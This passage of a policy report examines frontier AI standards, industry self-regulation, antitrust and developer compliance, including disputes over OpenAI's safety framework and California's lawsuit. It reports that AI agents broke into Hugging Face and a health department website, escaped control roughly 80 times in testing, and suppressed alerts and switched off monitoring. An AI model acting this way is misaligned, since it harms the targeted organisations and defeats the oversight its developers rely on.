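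According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a finished standard takes legal effect only after the Commission checks it against the Act and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The listing creates the presumption of compliance. The standard on quality management was among the first to complete this process. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its application to 14 October 2026.

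The EU then postponed the duties themselves, which the European Parliament and member states had already passed into law, partly because the standards committee was slow. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

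### How long revisions take

| Standard | Dates or time taken | Whose agreement it needed |
|---|---|---|
| ISO standards | Usually 18, 24 or 36 months | National standards bodies, by consensus |
| European quality-management standard | About nine months from the October 2025 decision to adoption, after earlier drafting | CEN and CENELEC's members, then the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | About 11 months from the call for participants to the final text | Appointed experts, then the Commission and the AI Board |
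| SB 53 | A year from the veto of SB 1047 to signature | California's legislature and governor |
| American chip export controls | A year from the first rule to the revision | The Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's framework | September 2023; main revisions in October 2024 and February 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's framework | December 2023; second version in April 2025 | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework | May 2024; revisions in February and September 2025 | Google DeepMind |

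The figure for ISO, the international standards body, comes from Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. The companies' main revisions in the table came seven to 16 months apart. That is faster than ISO, but not much faster than the experts who wrote the Code from scratch in under a year. The number of people who must agree seems to matter more than whether the standard is public or private, since the slowest process in the table is that of consensus committees in which companies take part.

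Companies can revise their standards faster than regulators when they want to, as OpenAI did when it tightened its procedures after the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that finds a gap in its safeguards can change its policy within days. No legislature can move that quickly, although an agency with emergency powers might act almost as fast.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped a promise to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It reasoned that a pause by one careful developer would do little for safety if less careful rivals carried on.

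The argument has some merit. If Anthropic had stopped for six months while others continued, the world might have had the same dangerous capabilities six months later, with one fewer careful company at the frontier. But critics can reply that the new condition, which limits the promise to pause to cases where the company has a significant lead, removes the promise when it matters most. The leading developers are usually too close together for any of them to have such a lead. If every company adopted the same condition, they could all agree that a model was too dangerous to build and still keep building it. The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

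The old promise was also meant to reassure people who could not see what happened inside the company. A promise gives much less reassurance if the company can withdraw it as soon as it becomes burdensome, even if the company has good reasons to do so.

SB 53 requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The developer doesn't need the state's permission, and the statute sets no minimum that would stop it from removing a promise to pause. The attorney general can act if a company breaks its current framework, but a company can avoid a violation by changing the framework first.

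A legislature could let a developer strengthen its framework at once but require, say, 60 days' notice before any weakening, with an official able to object. The developer could still respond quickly to a new danger, and outsiders would have time to argue before it removed a safeguard. But many changes are neither clearly stronger nor clearly weaker. For example, a developer might replace an outdated test with a better one and raise the pass mark at the same time.

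### Open standards and settled questions

Mueller and Yoo would give much of the work to open standards bodies, in which companies, academics and civil society write voluntary standards by consensus. They think such bodies can keep up with new technology better than regulators can. Regulators must carry out consultations and impact analyses, often again for each update, and they learn about new technology later than the people who build it. European lawmakers, for example, spent over a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system would have a single use, then had to overhaul it after ChatGPT was released.

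Mueller and Yoo accept that standards bodies recreate some of these delays, because the open procedures that make their work legitimate take time. They also warn against writing a standard too early. In the late 1980s many governments backed a set of networking standards that ISO had planned in advance. It proved too complex and lost to the protocols of the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose members wanted to see working software before they approved anything.

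Roberts and Ziosi, two Oxford researchers, are more doubtful about traditional bodies such as ISO. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as a case study. The interviewees thought these bodies' procedures were too slow for cutting-edge problems. They said that attempts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened points the others had nearly settled. ISO has faster procedures, but these are still slow compared with AI development and allow less scrutiny. Some leading developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from these bodies, which weakens the claim that a standards body hears about new technology first.

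The two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since Roberts and Ziosi also see a role for newer, quicker private groups. They would have the traditional bodies standardise well-established procedures, such as how a company manages risk, and leave detailed test methods to industry groups and government AI institutes. Fairness raises disputes about values that a test for bioweapons skills may not, but ISO's timeline of 18 to 36 months would be a problem for both.

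Roberts and Ziosi also point to a difference that weakens the analogy with the internet. Companies adopt a networking standard because their products will not work together without it. A safety standard mainly protects other people, so companies have less reason to adopt it unless they face pressure from the law or their customers.

For the hospital attack, their division of labour might have the law require tests for dangerous cyber capabilities. An international standard would set out how to plan the tests and who should review them. An industry group or a government institute would then specify the simulated network, the number of attempts and the pass mark, and replace them every few months. The details that go out of date soonest could then change fastest. Whoever writes them would also have a lot of power, because lowering the pass mark for safeguards could undo much of the law's effect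 without any change to the law or the standard.

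## What the authors of a standard stand to gain

Whoever sets the pass mark in a safety test can save one company months of work and add months of work for another. Companies and officials both have reasons to want that power, some of which have little to do with safety.

### Stigler's theory and a reply to it

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can give firms what they can't get in the market, above all control over who may compete with them. A few firms collect the gains from a rule that limits competition, while everyone else shares the costs, so those firms have more reason to supply the votes and money that politicians need.

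Suppose a rule raises the yearly profits of five firms by $100 million each and costs 100 million customers $5 each. The total gain and the total cost are both $500 million. Each firm could sensibly spend several million dollars lobbying for the rule, but hardly any customer would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $5.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits where trucks competed for their freight, and farmers who relied on trucks wanted high ones. The limits varied with the strength of both interests and with the quality of the roads. Heavy trucks damage roads, so a weight limit could protect both the road and the railway. An AI safety rule can likewise prevent harm while holding back a developer's rivals, so a rule may be useful even if a developer profits from it.

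The political scientist Daniel Carpenter replied to theories of this kind in *Protection without Capture* (2004). He argued that regulation can favour established firms even when no firm has captured the regulator, using drug approval as his main example. A regulator that fears for its reputation hesitates over products it knows little about. It learns more about a company that submits many products, so it can judge that company sooner. Patients also press hardest for the first drug against a disease, which helps companies that enter the market early.

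By the same reasoning, officials who had examined ten of Google's models would probably decide on the eleventh faster than on a newcomer's first model. The newcomer would lose as much time as it would under a captured regulator, but the remedy would be more testing staff or help for first-time applicants, rather than replacing the officials.

### Easy rules and expensive rules

Developers who write a standard can make it easy for themselves to meet by choosing measures they already take. In the earlier example of five developers, a standard made up of the practices most of them followed required nothing new of the two most careful.

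They can also gain from a demanding standard if it burdens their rivals more. Suppose a rule requires a monitoring system that costs $50 million a year regardless of company size. That is 0.25 per cent of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion, but more than 8 per cent for one with sales of $600 million. Both developers would be above SB 53's revenue threshold. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage, and compares it to a drug maker that designs an approval process too costly for makers of generics.

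A weak standard fits the first argument and a strict one fits the second, so we cannot tell from strictness alone whether the authors were serving themselves. Looking at who bears the costs is more useful. Developers who wanted to keep small rivals out would be unlikely to give them affordable access to a shared testing laboratory.

### Why a developer might want a common floor

A developer may also want a rule for its rivals because it would like to be more careful but would be at a disadvantage if it did so alone. Suppose companies A and B each choose between testing for two more months and releasing immediately. The scores below show what each outcome is worth to the companies, including the damage they would suffer from a serious accident.

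| | B tests for longer | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for longer | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A releases at once | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

A does better by releasing at once, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore end up with 5, although both would prefer 8. Each has a selfish reason to support a rule that makes both of them test, but each would release without testing if there were no such rule.

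Several developers describe their position in roughly these terms. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued that industry-led standards, developed alongside government oversight, could avoid a competitive "race to the bottom". An essay in Lawfare discusses a laboratory that says it would halt its most lucrative work if its competitors verifiably did the same.

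The argument also holds only if the rule covers every rival that could take advantage of the others' delay and somebody can detect cheating. If a third developer, C, stays outside the agreement, A and B may both be back in the position of the careful company that scores 3.

Even a minimum standard that developers agree on in good faith may be too low, because it leaves out losses to the public. Suppose one more week of testing would cost a developer $10 million, save it $6 million in expected losses and save hospitals $30 million. The total savings would exceed the cost, but developers who counted only their own costs and savings would leave the extra week out of the standard.

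### What officials stand to gain

An official who hopes to work for a laboratory may hesitate to antagonise it. Two contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53 have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Their moves don't show that anyone softened their advice, and such moves also spread expertise.

Officials also have a reason to favour rules that are easy to check. An agency can count the reports that arrive on time but not the attacks its rules prevent. A requirement to report within 15 days will therefore make the agency look effective sooner than a requirement to test as hard as a skilled attacker would, even if the testing protects hospitals better.

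Political pressure can make a regulator too lenient or too strict. A visible incident gives scattered citizens a shared grievance, which partly offsets the imbalance that Stigler described. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website, the country's prime minister announced a regulator with legislated standards and financial penalties, as Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports. An official who fears blame for the next such incident may demand too much caution, since few people notice the benefits lost when she delays a model.

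In Washington, much of the pressure has come from the president. *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* (Lima-Strong, 2026) describes an April session at which Democrats attacked Donald Trump's dismissal of two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, denied that White House officials had told him which cases to bring. The federal centre that tests AI models has faced similar pressure. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the administration replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months. A director in that position might find it hard to publish a test result that the White House disliked.

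### FINRA and its public supervisor

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would put the three competitors in charge of a common standard. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses professionals, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes.

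The government has a larger part in this than the word "self-regulatory" suggests. American law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA. FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and it hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. A brokerage that thought its rivals had written a rule to exclude it could therefore complain to the SEC, which has the power to reject the rule.

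FINRA still has plenty of critics. Kahn cites a former enforcement chief who said its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, though a consultancy that works on securities lawsuits thought at least 13 deserved it. The consultancy's count is not neutral, because it earns its living from such disputes, but zero is still strikingly low.

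### From a supervised body to an unsupervised one

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be federally overseen and funded mostly by industry, and its board would include independent experts and open-source developers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development.

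Hassabis hoped to have the body working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred something stronger, a federal agency like the one for aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release.

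Within days, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was reviewing a version of the plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and that would put AI safety under the SEC. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That may explain the choice of a financial regulator.

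The federal version then stalled. Stan relays that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, and 李 adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google carried on without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported their talks in mid-September. Two days later, OpenAI confirmed it was working with the other two on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the details come from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on people familiar with the matter. None of the companies immediately responded to a request for comment on that report, according to Asianet Newsable's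 *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

| Subject | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the plan | OpenAI confirmed joint work on a standards body | A tentative name, and a launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Government oversight | Hassabis proposed it in July | The body would start without it; some company representatives still hope for a link later |
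| Functions | Hassabis proposed that the body test models before release | Support for outside testers, rules for reporting incidents, guidance on earlier voluntary promises, and qualifications for auditors; its own testing undecided |
| Who is covered | Hassabis would cover any model above set benchmarks, open or closed, from any country | Meta and many open-source developers probably left out of the first evaluations; membership rules undecided |
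| Leadership | Nothing announced | A shortlist of former officials and investors, some of whom nobody had yet approached |
| Power to enforce | Hassabis wanted passing the tests to become a condition of sale | Not set out |

As far as public reports show, the companies had not launched the body by early December 2026. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis had by then stepped back from running Google's AI work and become Google DeepMind's chair. Meanwhile, the White House was pursuing its separate accord with six companies, including Meta and Nvidia. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes a White House statement that the six agreed to announce a timetable for new technical controls by the end of the year.

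The loss of federal oversight matters most for the definition of a "frontier" model. Hassabis would exempt models below the benchmarks, which protects start-ups and academics from the costs. But a start-up would lose its exemption when it became a serious competitor, and under the unsupervised plan its competitors might decide when that happened. 李 reports worries that open-source developers in particular could struggle to help write the standards. An excluded developer could appeal only to a court, because there would be no counterpart to the SEC.

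Funding could give the founders influence even if they had few seats on the board. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded evaluation with the credit-rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that only neutral funders pay for the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while companies pay for shared testing equipment. Neutral funders would have to be found first, but the arrangement would stop a developer from threatening to withdraw its money over a threshold it disliked.

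### The dispute over antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors. Courts condemn some, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A joint decision to delay new models could look like an agreement to restrict supply, which courts usually condemn without this weighing.

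*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside the laboratories that working together could attract antitrust scrutiny. Amodei asked in September 2026 for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A March 2026 essay in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC take the smaller step of announcing that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

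Ferguson was hostile to a waiver. He said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In his view, such companies want barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers, and their also requesting an exemption should make everyone "deeply suspicious". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, had already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, so it has an interest in the outcome.

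Some antitrust experts thought a waiver was unnecessary because existing doctrines allow companies to cooperate against catastrophic risks. They pointed to an official statement that companies may share information on cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also thought companies could talk about safety without a waiver.

The legal risk depends largely on what the companies want to agree on. Sharing a method of attack so that everyone can block it doesn't restrict anyone's output, and the existing guidance probably covers most of it. A coordinated slowdown is much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society justified by saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous, and said it was one for Congress. Developers who agreed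 to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October the companies were asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson's objection becomes stronger as the exemption widens. An exemption that covered only fixed-length pauses, open to any developer and with a government observer present, would give companies much less room to divide up customers or shut out a rival.

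The two sides partly disagree about whether competition between model developers is good. In August Ferguson called it "pretty ferocious" and treated the developers' almost weekly releases as a sign of health, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A month earlier, Hassabis had described the same race as a reason developers were moving faster than they understood the technology.

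### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. It wrote to Governor Newsom that smaller companies should not carry burdens meant for larger ones: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted compulsory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stricter cybersecurity throughout development.

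The request came a month after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had already tightened its own controls, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the same requirements could form a "moat" around established developers but might be necessary. The smallest companies would be exempt as long as the duties applied only above the $500 million revenue threshold. Developers just above it would be most at risk.

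OpenAI's motive is hard to infer from its request. A company that has just paid for expensive controls gains if its rivals must pay too, whether it wants to hurt them or only to avoid falling behind. It might also want to repair its reputation, or it might have learned from the break-in that the controls were necessary.

| Fact | If developers want an advantage over rivals | If developers want a common floor |
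|---|---|---|
| OpenAI asked for compulsory controls after tightening its own | Expected | Expected |
| Amodei asked for a federal agency that could block Anthropic's own releases | Surprising, unless he expects to influence the agency | Expected |
| Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academics | Surprising, though the exemption ends when they catch up | Expected, since they do not set the pace |
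| Zuckerberg opposed new federal rules | Surprising if the rules would protect all large developers, but not if they would protect only the three leaders | Surprising, unless he doubts the danger or hopes to gain while others slow down |
| The three companies went ahead without public oversight | Expected | Possible, but the floor would be easier to enforce with it |

The last row, apparently the critics' best evidence, is weaker than it seems. By the available accounts, three of the richest AI developers asked for a public body to provide federal oversight, and the administration failed to create one. This doesn't fit the simplest version of Stigler's theory either. Stigler could answer that Meta and Nvidia were also interested parties, as the railways and the farmers both were, and that the opponents won. But a theory that can explain either result this way is not much use for predicting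 which one will happen.

The standards body's first decisions would be better evidence of its founders' motives than their speeches. If it adopts the simulated hospital attack as a test, sets the pass mark just where the founders' current models succeed, and charges every developer the same large fee, critics will have a strong case that the founders want to hold back rivals. That case will be hard to make if the body's first important decision is to delay a profitable model from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and the company complies.

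## Whether developers have complied

Compliance means doing what a standard says, whether or not that lowers risk. It is easiest to check when the duty is to publish something, because anyone can look for the document. When the duty is to test a model thoroughly or protect its weights from theft, most of the evidence stays inside the company. We therefore know much more about whether developers have published the required documents than about whether they have met their testing and security duties.

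### The White House promises of 2023

The eight commitments that companies made to the White House have received closer scrutiny than any other voluntary AI standard. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories: the 15 companies listed earlier, plus Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

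On average, the companies earned 53 per cent of the points. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies.

Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the high scores don't show that the commitments changed how the leading companies behaved. The seven original signatories scored much higher than the eight that joined two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the original group's business practices better. A company that already hired outsiders to attack its models, for example, could earn credit for doing so without changing anything.

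The averages for particular commitments also need some interpretation:

| Commitment | Average score | Why the score may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made content | 92% | Companies with no audio or image models passed automatically; the eight that had such models averaged 84% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Every company earned a point for belonging to a government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave a government body non-public information |
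| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Probably accurate, since a company has to advertise a reward for it to work |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | A company may have good security and keep quiet about it |

The figure for model weights comes from the study's abstract. The body of the paper gives 22.9 per cent, which must be a mistake if, as it also reports, 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. The other five could then have earned at most ten of the 48 available points, or 21 per cent.

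A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had never promised to publish any, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company that encrypts its model weights and limits access to six engineers, but says nothing about it, would score lower than one that publishes a page about its strict access controls but lets hundreds of employees copy the weights. Wang and colleagues accept that too much openness about security can weaken it, but note that at least one company had published something on each of the three security questions.

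The promises were also vague about what a company had to do, which is partly why the two scorers disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, so a stricter reading would have produced lower scores. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

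Journalists at MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the companies directly. Wang and colleagues report that six of the seven original signatories replied, and that the journalists found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information or public reporting. Asking directly can reveal work that a company never published, but the company still chooses what to mention.

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

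The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check in one respect because they had a deadline. The text published by the UK government required each signatory to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. That summit took place in February 2025 (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025).

A few days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met the commitment in full. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, includes documents from Meta and xAI, but a published framework can still leave out something the company promised to include, such as a clear threshold.

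The Midas Project's finding is not comparable with the average score of 53 per cent, although it sounds worse. Under a test of full compliance, a company that meets nine of the ten parts of a promise fails, as does a company that meets none. All 16 companies in the White House study would have failed that test, because even OpenAI missed five of the 30 points.

Under the Seoul text, companies could also change their approach as the science developed if they explained the changes publicly. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause was therefore not automatically a breach. But the company had also promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a system whose risks it could not sufficiently mitigate. If it went ahead with such a system because a rival was close behind, it could comply with its new framework and still break the Seoul promise. An outsider would struggle to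 prove such a breach, because each company decides how much mitigation is sufficient.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relayed the report. The central claim appears to be true, since AISI said that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, and the British government did not deny the report when ITPro asked. A government spokesperson replied that the institute worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

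Anthropic's reasons are less clear. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a fuller account of the same report, says some British officials suspected that the American government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but that nobody had confirmed it. Anthropic declined to comment. The week before, it had said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad. The suspicion was at least reasonable, because in June that government had temporarily barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

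It is hard to call the decision a breach of any promise. The White House and Seoul commitments both include outside testing, but neither gives AISI a right to test every model, and Anthropic did give American organisations access to this one. Because the commitments name no tester, a developer can change testers whenever it likes. If Washington did ask Anthropic to withhold the model, no wording agreed with the British government could have helped much, because Anthropic would have had to choose between keeping a voluntary promise and complying with the government that controls its exports.

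### SB 53's first year

Anyone can read the safety frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires, but the statute exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027. Until then, outsiders have no official count of the incidents developers have reported.

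After ten months, California was still working out how to use the information. In November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment listed some of the basic choices the state still had to make, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort serious incident reports from trivial ones. A framework that names its subjects but gives little detail might or might not comply, depending on those choices.

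OpenAI's dealings with the state give some idea of what the public record leaves out. According to the state's later lawsuit, the company told the attorney general that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Many losses of control would not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so we cannot infer from that figure how many incidents the law required OpenAI to report.

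The reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. A company with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents to report, so it may look safer than a careful rival.

Monitoring can fail in ways the developer does not expect. OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Counts of reported incidents will be too low if models can keep incidents from being detected.

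### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 without safeguards required by the company's own safety framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires extra safeguards to stop models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or concealing what they can do.

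Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, and said its tests and internal safety advisers supported that view. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

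The critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy measures.

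Assuming that OpenAI did leave out the safeguards, whether it broke its framework depends on how two questions are answered:

| | The model lacked long-range autonomy | The model had long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber capability alone triggers the safeguards | Breach | Breach |
| Only high cyber capability combined with autonomy triggers them | No breach | Breach |

OpenAI needs to be right on both questions. Lawyers can judge the wording, but the autonomy question has to be answered by someone who can run and interpret the tests. If that question went to court, the court would hear mainly from OpenAI's experts unless the state had hired its own.

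The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not comment, even to confirm or deny an investigation. That left the framework's meaning unsettled. A safety framework under SB 53 is a bit like both a contract and a rule, because the company writes it and the state can punish the company for breaking it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they tend to interpret an unclear rule in favour of a defendant who faces punishment, which would help the company.

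OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. Explaining the wording in a safety report on release day has nearly the same effect but gives outsiders no chance to object beforehand. If California accepts such explanations, developers will be able to reinterpret their commitments in their own favor when they need to, but rejecting all of them would give developers less reason to explain their frameworks.

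Disputes over a model's level can be even harder to settle when the model is unreleased. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its highest level, "critical". OpenAI decides whether a model has reached that level, and outsiders cannot test an unreleased model to check. If the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had already reached the critical level, the framework required OpenAI to have those safeguards in place. Otherwise, OpenAI may have followed its framework and still lost control of them.

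### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state had already opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

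IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of breaking the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The suit also alleges that the company's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

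Neither claim is brought under SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisances, both much older than any law on AI. SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices and the state can therefore use a breach of another statute to prove its claim. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, the same facts could support a case under SB 53.

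The older laws probably suit this case better. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk, so the state would have to connect a break-in at one company to a much larger disaster. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can challenge any misleading safety claim. It can also ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to take away any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct.

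The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes the state's overall account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had found.

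Pusateri has a point about the other laboratories. Reuters notes that several AI companies have disclosed similar break-outs, often weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Suing the company with the best-known incident may be a sensible use of a prosecutor's limited staff, but it is weak evidence of who complies best. As of November, no court had ruled on either claim in the suit.

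If the allegations are true, the inquiry shows that a legal power to demand documents may achieve little against a company that resists. The state learned that there were roughly 80 incidents, but not what happened in most of them. The total is not much use for finding out which safeguard failed.

California also had something to lose by suing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that companies in the state had attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The suit is not what we would expect if officials protect a rich local industry, although the Hugging Face attack had received so much attention that doing nothing might have been risky too.

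### Enforcement in Europe

There is much less to report from the European Union, where the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026. At the end of that month, it sent formal requests for information, which open an inquiry but do not accuse anyone of a breach.

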